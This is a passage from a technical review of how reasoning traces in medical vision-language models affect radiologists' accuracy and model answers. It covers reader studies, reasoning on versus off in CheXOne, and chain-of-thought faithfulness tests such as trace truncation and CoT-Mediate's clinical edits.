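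The researchers did not vary the quality of the rationales independently of the cases. Wrong suggestions with good rationales may have come mainly from cases where the wrong diagnosis resembled the right one, and readers might have accepted those suggestions even with a poor explanation. Kayser and colleagues' comparison is stronger on this point because participants saw suggestions with and without explanations.

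### What expertise changes

In the Seoul study, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). Acceptance was more likely with a better rationale (1.71), so a step up in expertise roughly cancelled a step up in rationale quality (0.54 × 1.71 = 0.92). Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but this effect was weaker (0.80).

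The model's confidence had the strongest association with what the researchers call adequate interaction, which presumably means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. The odds ratio was 3.82, compared with 2.06 for the reader's expertise. If the model tended to be more confident when it was right, readers who trusted its confident suggestions would usually be right too, so the association doesn't necessarily mean that confident wording persuades people. It was weaker among experts, who may rely more on their own reading of the image.

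In a related study, Song and colleagues gave readers more control over the model's reasoning. The study appeared in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in May 2026, and Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarizes the results. Five thoracic radiologists and five residents read 93 complex chest cases from CT, MRI and PET/CT, with no X-rays. They first chose a diagnosis unaided, then saw a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had received their written description of the findings.

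| | Residents | Thoracic radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's accuracy with their descriptions | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| Readers' accuracy without Gemini | 56.8% | Not given in the summary |
| Readers' accuracy with Gemini | 65.2% | No significant change |

Gemini was right in only 52.7% of cases when it worked directly from the images, so even residents' descriptions gave better results than the images.

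The residents' final accuracy was higher than both their unaided accuracy and Gemini's, so they must have overridden some of its mistakes rather than simply copying its first choice. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) uses the term "diagnostic complementarity" in describing how a radiologist and an AI system can do better together than either can alone. Some of the gain might still come from a second look at the cases, which could have helped even without Gemini.

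Gemini has only the resident's description to work from, which limits what a reader can learn from its reasoning. If the resident overlooks a small nodule, Gemini has no way to find it, and its argument may be consistent with everything the resident wrote and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. It can correct mistakes in interpreting the findings but not in seeing them. A chest X-ray VLM could in principle correct both, provided that its trace accurately describes the image.

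The same pattern appeared in brain MRI. Severin Schramm and colleagues found that a language model was more accurate with input from more experienced readers but helped them less (AuntMinnie, *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*). Less experienced readers have the most to gain from an explanation, but the Seoul results suggest that they are also the easiest to mislead.

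### Whether radiologists can use the reasoning to catch errors

A good practical reason to show the trace is that it can show the radiologist where to look and what to look for. Given only the word "pneumothorax", a radiologist has to search the whole X-ray for air outside the lung. A trace might describe a thin line near the top of the right lung, with no lung markings beyond it. If the line isn't there, or is only the edge of a skin fold, the radiologist can dismiss the diagnosis. NV-Reason-CXR-3B's readers complained that, with the list of abnormalities, they had to read the X-ray again to locate and describe each one.

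*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) describes GazeX, a chest X-ray model trained on radiologists' gaze and reasoning. It links each finding to a region of the image so that radiologists can verify or edit its suggestions before finalizing the report.

Kayser and colleagues provide some evidence that linking text to the image helps. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice (a good explanation for a right suggestion or a poor one for a wrong suggestion), participants who saw both text and a saliency map were 6.3% more accurate than those who saw no explanation, and 7.1% more accurate than those who saw text alone. When quality and correctness didn't match, the combination seemed to reduce accuracy by 3.9%, although this result was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

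The best evidence in favor of reasoning comes from CT and MRI. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 published cases in free text. One group had no AI support, and the other three saw either a diagnosis from GPT-4, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

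Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone. The second difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be very small. Even the "diagnosis alone" averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognize when the model is wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's.

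| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis alone | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong answers far less often when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning than when it listed five diagnoses, but about as often as when it gave the diagnosis alone. The 30.4% figure comes from only four cases, because GPT-4 was right in the other 16.

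The reasoning had its clearest effect when the model's diagnosis was right but its explanation was wrong. Radiologists matched the diagnosis in 94.0% of these cases, slightly more often than when the explanation was also right. This was good for their accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that they checked the steps to test the diagnosis. The matches also include radiologists who would have reached the same diagnosis unaided.

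GPT-4 got 80% of diagnoses right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave the diagnosis alone, a difference of one case in 20. If radiologists followed the right answer in that case 90% of the time and would otherwise all have got it wrong, that case would add 4.5 points to their average accuracy, more than half of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better than those who saw the diagnosis alone. When they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the effect of the reasoning was not significant. They note that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

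No comparable experiment appears to exist for chest X-ray traces. Myronenko and colleagues compared a list of findings with full reasoning but didn't measure accuracy. Kayser and colleagues measured accuracy, but with short explanations and readers who weren't radiologists. A direct test would show radiologists the same model answers, with the trace visible for a randomly chosen half of them, and count over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

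CheXOne's accuracy makes such a test harder to run. It answers 96.2% of ReXVQA questions correctly, so researchers would need more than 500 randomly chosen questions to get 20 wrong answers. They could include extra wrong answers on purpose, as Kayser and colleagues did, but radiologists who see a model fail in 30% of cases may check its reasoning more carefully than they would in a clinic where it is nearly always right.

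## Answers with the reasoning switched on and off

Ratings and reader studies measure how people respond to a trace. The simplest way to test how a trace affects the model's answers is to have the model answer the same questions with and without one.

CheXOne has a Reasoning mode, which adds a request for step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, and an Instruction mode, which leaves it out. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.9617 on ReXVQA with reasoning and 0.9468 without it. They suggest Instruction mode for users who care more about speed, because a trace takes extra time to generate.

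### What the 1.5-point gain contains

The ReXVQA test set has 40,858 questions, so these scores correspond to about 1,565 wrong answers with reasoning and 2,174 without, a 28% reduction.

The scores also set a lower limit on how often both modes are right:

0.9617 + 0.9468 − 1 = 0.9085

CheXOne therefore gets at least 90.85% of the questions right whether reasoning is on or off. For most questions, it doesn't need a written trace to reach the correct answer.

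The net gain of 609 doesn't show how many answers changed. Reasoning could have corrected 609 answers and spoiled none, or corrected more than 609 and made some right answers wrong. The table gives the two extremes that fit the published scores.

| Result | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both modes | 38,684 | 37,119 |
| Right only with reasoning | 609 | 2,174 |
| Right only without reasoning | 0 | 1,565 |
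| Wrong in both modes | 1,565 | 0 |

In the last column, reasoning spoils about seven answers for every ten it corrects. The paper doesn't report which column is closer to the truth, although the test it names for paired results, McNemar's test, uses exactly these counts. If b answers are right only with reasoning and c only without, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. The statistic is 609 for the fewest changes and about 99 for the most, so chance can't explain the gain if both modes answered the full test set.

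They probably did, but the paper's confidence interval for the reasoning score, 0.952 to 0.974, is about six times as wide as expected for 40,858 questions. It would fit about 1,200. With so few, the gain would be significant for the fewest changes (about 18) but not for the most (about 3).

The average is also a poor measure of whether reasoning helps with questions about size and position, where it seems most likely to help. Only 171 test questions are of this kind, while about 73% of the test set consists of questions about which finding is present or which is absent. If reasoning raised accuracy on those 171 by 20 points, the overall score would rise by less than 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two modes by question type.

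### Why a gain in accuracy is not mediation

Switching the trace off shows how well the model does without it. It doesn't show mediation, which is whether the trace's content affects the answer when the trace is present. Performance can drop without the trace even if its content has no effect on the answer, and can stay the same even if the content does affect it.

In the invented question about a left pleural effusion, the model might detect the blunt costophrenic angle without a trace and answer yes. With a trace, it might write "blunt" and base its answer on that word, so that changing the word to "sharp" would change the answer to no. The trace is then a mediator, even though switching it off leaves the correct answer unchanged. Many of the 90.9% of questions that CheXOne gets right in both modes could be like this.

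Turning reasoning on might also raise accuracy even if the words in the trace are irrelevant to the answer. A language model runs its whole network again for each token it writes, and later tokens can use the results of the earlier runs. A trace of 100 tokens therefore gives the model 100 more rounds of computation before it chooses an option.

### What else differs between the two modes

CheXOne's second training stage, which rewarded correct answers, always used the reasoning prompt, so only the reasoning mode got practice at that stage. Some of the 1.5 points may come from this extra practice.

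Instruction mode probably benefited from the second stage too, because both modes use the same parameters. The model scored 0.892 after the first stage, presumably with reasoning, since that was the default. The finished model scores 0.9468 without writing any reasoning. If the first-stage model was about as accurate without a trace, almost four-fifths of the second stage's improvement is there when the trace is off. (It may have been more accurate without one, because its ReXVQA training questions had no traces.)

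Two modes that share parameters are hard to separate, as an experiment on text-only models shows. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long "thinking" passage. They trained the models on mathematics with GRPO, only in the non-thinking mode. The largest model's accuracy on competition problems in that mode rose from 17% to 43%. They then replaced the small part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes with its values from before the training. This removed 75% of the improvement, so much of the apparent new skill in the non-thinking mode came from the thinking mode. CheXOne's training ran in the opposite direction, so its Instruction mode may likewise draw on what the model learned while reasoning.

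Three controls would help separate these explanations:

| Control | How it works | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal training | Repeat the second stage from the same starting point, but reward direct answers | Whether the gain remains when both modes have had the same practice |
| Filler text | Replace the trace with meaningless text of the same length | Whether extra tokens help whatever they say |
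| Another case's trace | Insert a trace that the model wrote for a different patient's X-ray | Whether the trace has to describe this X-ray |

If CheXOne still scored about 96% with filler text in place of its reasoning trace, that score would not depend on the trace's content. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because the model was not trained on filler and might simply handle it badly. Using another patient's trace would reduce this problem, since the text would still read normally. Editing one detail of the model's own trace would test more precisely whether the answer follows the content.

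The last two controls require no training, and Zhang and colleagues have released the model. Equal training requires more compute, since the second stage took about 1,300 GPU-hours.

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started from a general VLM with two billion parameters and used GRPO to train one version to reason before answering and another to give only the answer. The second version received no accuracy reward if it wrote any text outside the answer. They trained each version on one type of medical image at a time and tested it on all eight types.

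Average accuracy was 69.91% with reasoning and 72.48% without. For models trained and tested on X-rays, it was 95.85% with reasoning and 97.09% without. Reasoning improved accuracy on ultrasound, from 54.43% to 57.31%. Lai and colleagues suggest that without good medical examples to learn from, the reasoning version relied on patterns learned from general images. CheXOne was trained on 4.5 million traces before its reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that equal training would erase its gain, only that the gain can't be assumed.

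### Medical models that do worse when they reason

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs on five sets of questions about medical images: Path-VQA, SLAKE, VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA. They prompted each model either to answer in a word or phrase or to reason step by step and box the answer, in almost the same words as CheXOne's prompt. The table shows average accuracy over the five sets.

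| Model | Type | Direct answer | With reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | Closed, general | 58.41% | 57.02% | −1.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open, general | 62.43% | 59.10% | −3.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed, general | 50.47% | 46.22% | −4.25 |
| InternVL3-8B | Open, general | 63.17% | 58.19% | −4.98 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Closed, general | 72.13% | 67.04% | −5.09 |
| Lingshu-7B | Medical | 70.41% | 61.87% | −8.54 |
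| Hulu-Med-7B | Medical | 76.42% | 62.09% | −14.33 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was InternVL3 on Path-VQA, where accuracy rose by 0.08 points. But Qwen3-VL did better with reasoning on five general benchmarks.

Results in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) are also mostly negative, but more mixed. Qwen2.5 became significantly less accurate on colon pathology, retinal images and endoscopy when it reasoned first. Llama3.2 improved on colon pathology, and Gemma3 improved on endoscopy but got worse on other tasks. In one example, Mistral3.1 detected a polyp only when it reasoned, but wrongly labeled it a tumor.

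Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak perception. A model that reasons before answering describes the image in words, then relies increasingly on that description. If it describes a faint opacity as normal lung, the later steps build on that mistake. A model that answers directly doesn't have to write a description first.

To test this, they blurred the images, removed them, or replaced them with black ones. Each time, accuracy fell more with reasoning than with direct answers. But a model that does fairly well on a black image must be guessing from the question, so the higher score for direct answers may come partly from better guesses.

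They also gave four models two aids on SLAKE: a box marking the relevant region and a description of the image written by an expert-level model. The table shows how many percentage points answers with reasoning scored above (+) or below (−) direct answers.

| Model | No aids | Both aids |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −5.75 | +0.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | −5.28 | +0.18 |
| Lingshu-7B | −6.23 | +0.20 |
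| Hulu-Med-7B | −24.13 | −10.65 |

Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal for the first three models, but leads of 0.1 to 0.2 points are effectively ties. With the description alone, all four models still scored lower with reasoning on than off.

The aids helped, and incorrect boxes and descriptions made reasoning worse, which fits the perception explanation. But a good description may come close to stating the answer. Qwen3-VL's direct answers also improved by 10 points with the description, so both modes may have drawn the answer from the text.

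The two prompts also require different answer formats. Some questions are open-ended, and a boxed answer after a long argument may match the expected wording less well than a single word. This could account for part of the drop, perhaps especially for a medical model that usually gives short answers. The description might reduce this problem too, by supplying the expected term.

### More confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong

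Reasoning can also make it harder to recognize which answers are wrong. A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and software can use the probability of the answer to decide which cases a person should check. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that this probability becomes a less reliable guide to which answers are wrong when VLMs reason, even on tasks where the models become more accurate.

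Questions fell into four groups when reasoning was switched on: the answer became right, stayed right, became wrong or stayed wrong. The model's probability for its answer tended to rise in all four. If a system sent every answer below 90% to a radiologist, a wrong answer at 70% would be reviewed, but the same answer at 98% after reasoning would not.

Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It is 1 if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, and about 0 if confidence is no better than random at identifying errors. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, without and then with reasoning. In the last column, confidence is based on how many of ten sampled answers agree.

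| Questions | Accuracy | PRR, answer probability | PRR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert-level problems (MMMU-Pro-Vision) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

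Welch and colleagues argue that the answer is usually determined in the trace, before the model gives its final answer. In CheXOne's central airway example, a high probability for "A" would mostly reflect agreement with the trace, and would be just as high if the trace were wrong about the X-ray.

To test this on OK-VQA, they took 3,900 traces that mentioned the final answer and masked each mention while keeping the answer fixed. The PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The words in the trace therefore affect how strongly the model favors its answer. But because the answer was fixed, the experiment can't show whether the model would have chosen a different one.

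On three of the four datasets, agreement between repeated answers was a better signal when reasoning was switched on. This gives some support to using CheXOne's self-consistency score to flag doubtful cases, though not to catch errors that the model repeats. None of Welch and colleagues' datasets is medical, so the effect may be larger or smaller on X-rays.

### Why CheXOne gains where other models lose

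CheXOne learned to reason about chest X-rays specifically, and its second training stage rewarded the answers it gave after reasoning. Wu and colleagues changed only the prompt. Their medical models may have had more practice with direct answers. If so, that practice favored direct answers in their comparison, just as CheXOne's training favors reasoning in its own.

The difference also fits the perception explanation. CheXOne trained on other ReXVQA questions and answers 94.7% of the test questions correctly without a trace, so it can evidently detect most of what those questions cover. A trace that starts from accurate observations is less likely to go wrong. Reasoning might reduce its accuracy on harder images or on X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital. Running the model on such images with and without reasoning would test this.

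ReXVQA's multiple-choice format may also help. The model only has to choose a letter, so a long trace can't lead it to word the answer incorrectly.

The results on confidence are compatible with CheXOne's gain, since Qwen3-VL-8B became more accurate on MathVista while its answer probabilities became less informative. CheXOne could have the same problem, but Zhang and colleagues don't report its answer probabilities. Comparing them for right and wrong answers, with reasoning on and off, would show whether its 1,565 remaining errors are harder to catch.

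## Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

An edit can change a single statement in the reasoning while keeping the length and format the same, whereas switching the reasoning off removes its content, length and format all at once. If the answer changes after the edit, the content of that statement must have affected the answer.

### Four tests on text-only models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed four tests of this kind for text-only models. Most of their experiments used a 175-billion-parameter language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces were short, averaging four sentences.

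| Test | What the researchers did | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer | Whether the later sentences still affect the answer |
| Adding mistakes | Replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there | Whether the answer depends on what the steps state |
| Paraphrasing | Had a language model reword the start of the trace, then let the tested model finish it | Whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss |
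| Filler | Replaced the trace with rows of dots | Whether extra computation helps by itself |

The dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't explain what this model gained from reasoning. Rewording the trace made almost no difference either.

Results from the other two tests varied widely across questions. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the trace or inserted the mistake.

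| Questions | Accuracy without → with a trace | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% → 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing a trace raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, but AQuA was the only dataset whose answers depended more on the trace. Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning would not have revealed this dependence.

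The model answered 96% of the ARC Easy questions correctly without a trace, and its answers barely depended on the trace when it wrote one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can answer confidently without it. In line with this, a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one on seven of the eight sets.

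One of their examples shows why it isn't enough to count changed answers. The question says that 30% of people in an invented country own a television and 24% of those own at least four, then asks what percentage of all the people own at least four. The correct option is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The mistake clearly affected the answer, but neither 4.67% nor 7.2% follows from the altered reasoning.

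### Changing one clinical detail

Bhowal and Mahanta adapted the method to medical VLMs in a test called CoT-Mediate, which avoids the problem in the television example by comparing the new answer with the one that the edit implies. The steps are:

1. The VLM receives an image and a question, and writes a trace and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, changes one clinical detail in the trace: the side of the body, whether a finding is present, or its severity, size, location, density or diagnosis. It also states the implied answer, going by the edited text alone.
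3. The researchers keep the item if the edit changes exactly one detail, contradicts the original, and implies a different answer.
4. The VLM receives the edited trace with the same image and question, and answers again.

The edited trace reaches the model in two ways. *Re-prompting* puts it in a new prompt after the word "Evidence", so the model receives it as outside information. *Prefix-forcing* puts it in place of the model's own reasoning, and the model writes only the answer. Nothing in the prefix-forced text indicates that someone else wrote the reasoning.

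One of the traces in the study reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". Suppose the question was whether the heart is enlarged, the model answered yes, and GPT-4o-mini changed "enlarged" to "normal in size". The implied answer is now no. The answers in this table are invented:

| | Re-prompting | Prefix-forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The X-ray, the question and the edited sentence, labeled as evidence | The X-ray, the original request to reason, and the edited sentence in place of the model's reasoning |
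| New answer | Yes | No |
| Class | Decoupled | Faithful mediation |

If the model had replied with something other than yes or no, the result would be incoherent.

The Mediation Faithfulness Score (MFS) is the share of eligible items in which the model gives the implied answer:

MFS = items with the implied answer / eligible items

The invented item would count toward the score for prefix-forcing but not for re-prompting. To decide which items are eligible, Bhowal and Mahanta first give the model its own unedited trace by the same method. They compare the implied answer with the answer from that run, because giving a trace back to the model can change its answer even without an edit.

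### Results for two medical models

Bhowal and Mahanta tested LLaVA-Med, which has about seven billion parameters, and a version of MedGemma with four billion. The test images came from VQA-RAD, a dataset of questions that clinicians wrote about head CT and MRI, chest X-rays and abdominal CT. The results cover questions with a fixed set of answers, and nearly all of these are yes-or-no questions.

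| Result | LLaVA-Med, re-prompting | LLaVA-Med, prefix-forcing | MedGemma, re-prompting | MedGemma, prefix-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful mediation (MFS) | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Decoupled | 63.7% | 23.8% | 44.1% | 38.4% |
| Incoherent | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer changed after a mere paraphrase | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

The last row is a control in which GPT-4o-mini reworded each trace without changing any clinical fact. The models nearly always kept their answers, so the much higher rates of changed answers after a clinical edit are not a reaction to new wording.

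LLaVA-Med's answers seem to depend on its reasoning in most cases under prefix-forcing but in only a minority under re-prompting. Of the 460 items eligible under both methods, 190 counted as faithful only under prefix-forcing and 7 only under re-prompting. For MedGemma, the corresponding counts were 42 and 24 of 364 items, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.036).

Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that re-prompting gives a lower bound on mediation. This holds for the averages but not for every kind of edit. MedGemma followed changes of location more often under re-prompting (47.2% of cases) than under prefix-forcing (42.1%), though each group had fewer than 40 items.

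The bound also depends on the instruction in the re-prompt, "Base your answer ONLY on the Evidence text below". Without that line, the share of MedGemma's answers that changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9%. About a sixth of the changes therefore came from the model obeying the instruction. Removing the instruction would also widen the gap between the two methods for MedGemma from 5 points to about 15.

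Removing the line did not significantly change LLaVA-Med's rate, which went from 36.3% to 38.0%. Bhowal and Mahanta infer that this model responds to the content of the text and not to the instruction to trust it. Another possibility is that instructions in general have little effect on the model, since it kept its answer in most cases even when instructed to use only the edited text.

### The label on the text and its position

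In another experiment, Bhowal and Mahanta left out the instruction to trust the edited text. They kept the text the same and changed only the label in front of it. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

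MedGemma gave slightly less weight to text attributed to a student than to text attributed to a senior radiologist. LLaVA-Med gave the two equal weight but discounted text that the prompt described as the model's own. It gave the answer implied by that text in 16.0% of cases, compared with 73.5% when the same kind of edit was put in place of its own reasoning.

Telling a model "you found this earlier" does not test whether it uses its reasoning, because the model can accept or reject that statement like any other claim. Prefix-forcing is a better test of mediation because it makes no such claim and puts the edited words where the model's own trace normally is when it writes its answer. However, it requires control over the text that the model continues, which companies that offer a model only through a chat interface may not allow.

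### Which details the models followed

The average score hides large differences between kinds of edits:

| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med, re-prompting | LLaVA-Med, prefix-forcing | MedGemma, re-prompting | MedGemma, prefix-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Location | 28.6% | 54.5% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
| Density | 23.5% | 47.1% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
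| Laterality (left or right) | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

Laterality matters because a mistake about the side can lead a doctor to treat the wrong lung. It was the detail LLaVA-Med tracked least. Bhowal and Mahanta say the same of MedGemma, but under prefix-forcing that model followed changes of density and location even less often. The laterality figures come from only 29 items for LLaVA-Med (95% confidence interval about 8% to 35%) and 38 for MedGemma (about 32% to 63%).

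Edits that change whether a finding is present or absent raise the overall scores. They make up 285 of the 479 eligible LLaVA-Med items under prefix-forcing and 171 of the 406 MedGemma items. Without them, LLaVA-Med's score would fall from 73.5% to about 55%, and MedGemma's from 61.6% to about 52%.

### When an edit to the reasoning is an edit to the answer

Presence and absence are also the details closest to the answer. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, a trace that describes it as enlarged already contains the answer. After an edit to "normal in size", the model only has to turn that phrase into "no". Doing so shows that the model can use the line before the answer, but not that it reasons from observations to a conclusion.

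The traces averaged only 10.7 words for LLaVA-Med and 29.5 for MedGemma, which left little room for anything besides the answer. Bhowal and Mahanta don't report how many traces explicitly stated the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that their model almost always stated it in the last steps of a trace. Paraphrasing a whole trace would therefore have repeated the answer, so in their paraphrasing test they reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest.

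Bhowal and Mahanta point out that one changed detail alters a larger share of a short trace than of a long one. They conclude that their decoupling rate for LLaVA-Med is conservative, meaning that the model might ignore edits more often if its traces were longer. This is also a reason for caution about the 73.5%.

It is also unclear whether LLaVA-Med's traces came before its answers, because the researchers don't specify the order. The model didn't use the requested format, so they separated out the answer and treated the rest of the output as the trace. If the output was "Yes, the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged", the model wrote the justification after answering, so the justification can't have produced the answer. Prefix-forcing would then test the model with the trace before the answer, an order it doesn't normally use.

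An edit further from the conclusion would be more informative. In the invented question about a left pleural effusion, a researcher could change the costophrenic angle from "blunt" to "sharp", delete everything after that sentence, and let the model finish the trace and answer. To reach "no", the model would have to draw the inference itself. This is close to the original test with added mistakes. Its drawback is that the model may use the image to correct the error.

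### Sensitivity and necessity

Even when a well-placed edit to the trace changes the answer, it shows only that the answer is sensitive to the trace's content. The model might have given its original answer without any trace, so the edit doesn't show that the original trace was necessary.

A model might answer yes to the effusion question from the image alone, yet switch to no when someone changes "blunt" to "sharp" in its trace. The edit shows that the trace can affect the answer, but not how much the original answer depended on it.

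In CoT-Mediate's control runs, Bhowal and Mahanta also asked each question with the image and no trace. On the eligible items, only 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's differed from those the models gave when they received their own unedited traces as evidence. Editing the trace under re-prompting changed far more answers (36.3% and 55.9%). This roughly indicates that many of the answers that changed with a false trace would have stayed the same with no trace.

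Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, raise the same problem for text-only models. A planted mistake may lead the model to favor the text in its context over the reasoning it would otherwise have used. They also describe the opposite error, in which someone deletes or corrupts a step but the model recovers the missing information from its parameters and keeps its answer, even though it did rely on that information. A VLM may also recover the information from the image, which is still part of the input.

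Redundant evidence can also hide an answer's dependence on the trace. If a trace mentions both a blunt angle and fluid with a curved upper edge, and only the first sign is edited, the second still supports an effusion. CoT-Mediate would count an unchanged answer as decoupled, unless GPT-4o-mini had classified the edited trace as still implying yes.

### Problems with the edited text

An edited trace may differ from anything the model would write. It describes a normal heart while the X-ray shows an enlarged one, and the model may handle this conflict differently from its usual input. The paraphrase control rules out an effect of wording but not of the conflict, because a paraphrase still agrees with the image.

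One of the checks on the edits also made small changes less likely to be kept. To reject edits that changed almost nothing, Bhowal and Mahanta set a limit of 0.75 on the overlap between the two texts, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Changing one word in a trace of ten distinct words gives 9/11 = 0.82, which is over the limit. GPT-4o-mini then had to try again, up to three times, and if every attempt failed a check, the researchers kept the least similar version. Most of the text still stayed the same, with an average overlap of 0.76 for LLaVA-Med and 0.86 for MedGemma.

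Another approach uses only text that the model produces itself. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) mentions Thought Anchors, a method that estimates the importance of individual sentences from 100 repeated runs. On an X-ray with an unclear costophrenic angle, a model might write "blunt" in some runs and "sharp" in others, and researchers could compare the answers that follow. This avoids unnatural text, but it only works where the model's descriptions vary between runs.

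No radiologist checked the edits or the implied answers. Bhowal and Mahanta argue that any systematic error affects both delivery methods alike, so it largely cancels when they subtract one score from the other. The error would still distort each method's score. Suppose a model follows 80% of edits under one method and 40% under the other, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly marks one edit in ten as changing the answer. If the model rightly keeps its answer in those cases, the scores fall to 72% and 36%.

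Such errors could partly explain the low laterality scores. If the question is only whether there is an effusion, moving it from the left to the right doesn't change the answer. But the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to make an edit that would change the answer, which may have encouraged it to report a different answer anyway. A model that correctly kept answering yes would then count as decoupled.

On yes-or-no questions, any change of answer matches the implied answer because there is only one other option. Even a random change therefore counts as faithful mediation, although the low paraphrase rates suggest that random changes were rare. Questions with four options would be a stricter test.

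Finally, both models are small, and LLaVA-Med answered only 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. A model that gets so little from the image is likely to depend on text. MedGemma answered 80.8% correctly and followed fewer of the edits under prefix-forcing. Bhowal and Mahanta acknowledge that the work needs more models, other datasets and expert checks of the edits.

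### Cutting the trace short in general VLMs

Truncation avoids unnatural edits because the model wrote every word that remains. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) applied truncation to 18 general-purpose VLMs, using non-medical questions on mathematics, physics and school science. They made the model answer after each step of the trace and recorded the probability it gave each option.

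The models often reached their final answer before the trace began or within its first few steps. Later steps mostly raised the probability the models assigned to that answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues call this "answer inertia".

On a set of mathematics questions with diagrams, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they kept more of the trace, while models trained only to follow instructions changed little. On the school science questions, most models of both types were already accurate after the first steps.

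Two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B illustrate the difference. The table shows how many correct answers each model gave to 436 of the mathematics questions, in the version of the questions with the fullest text.

| Version | Right before any reasoning | Right after reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (trained to follow instructions) | 272 | 338 | 96 | 30 |
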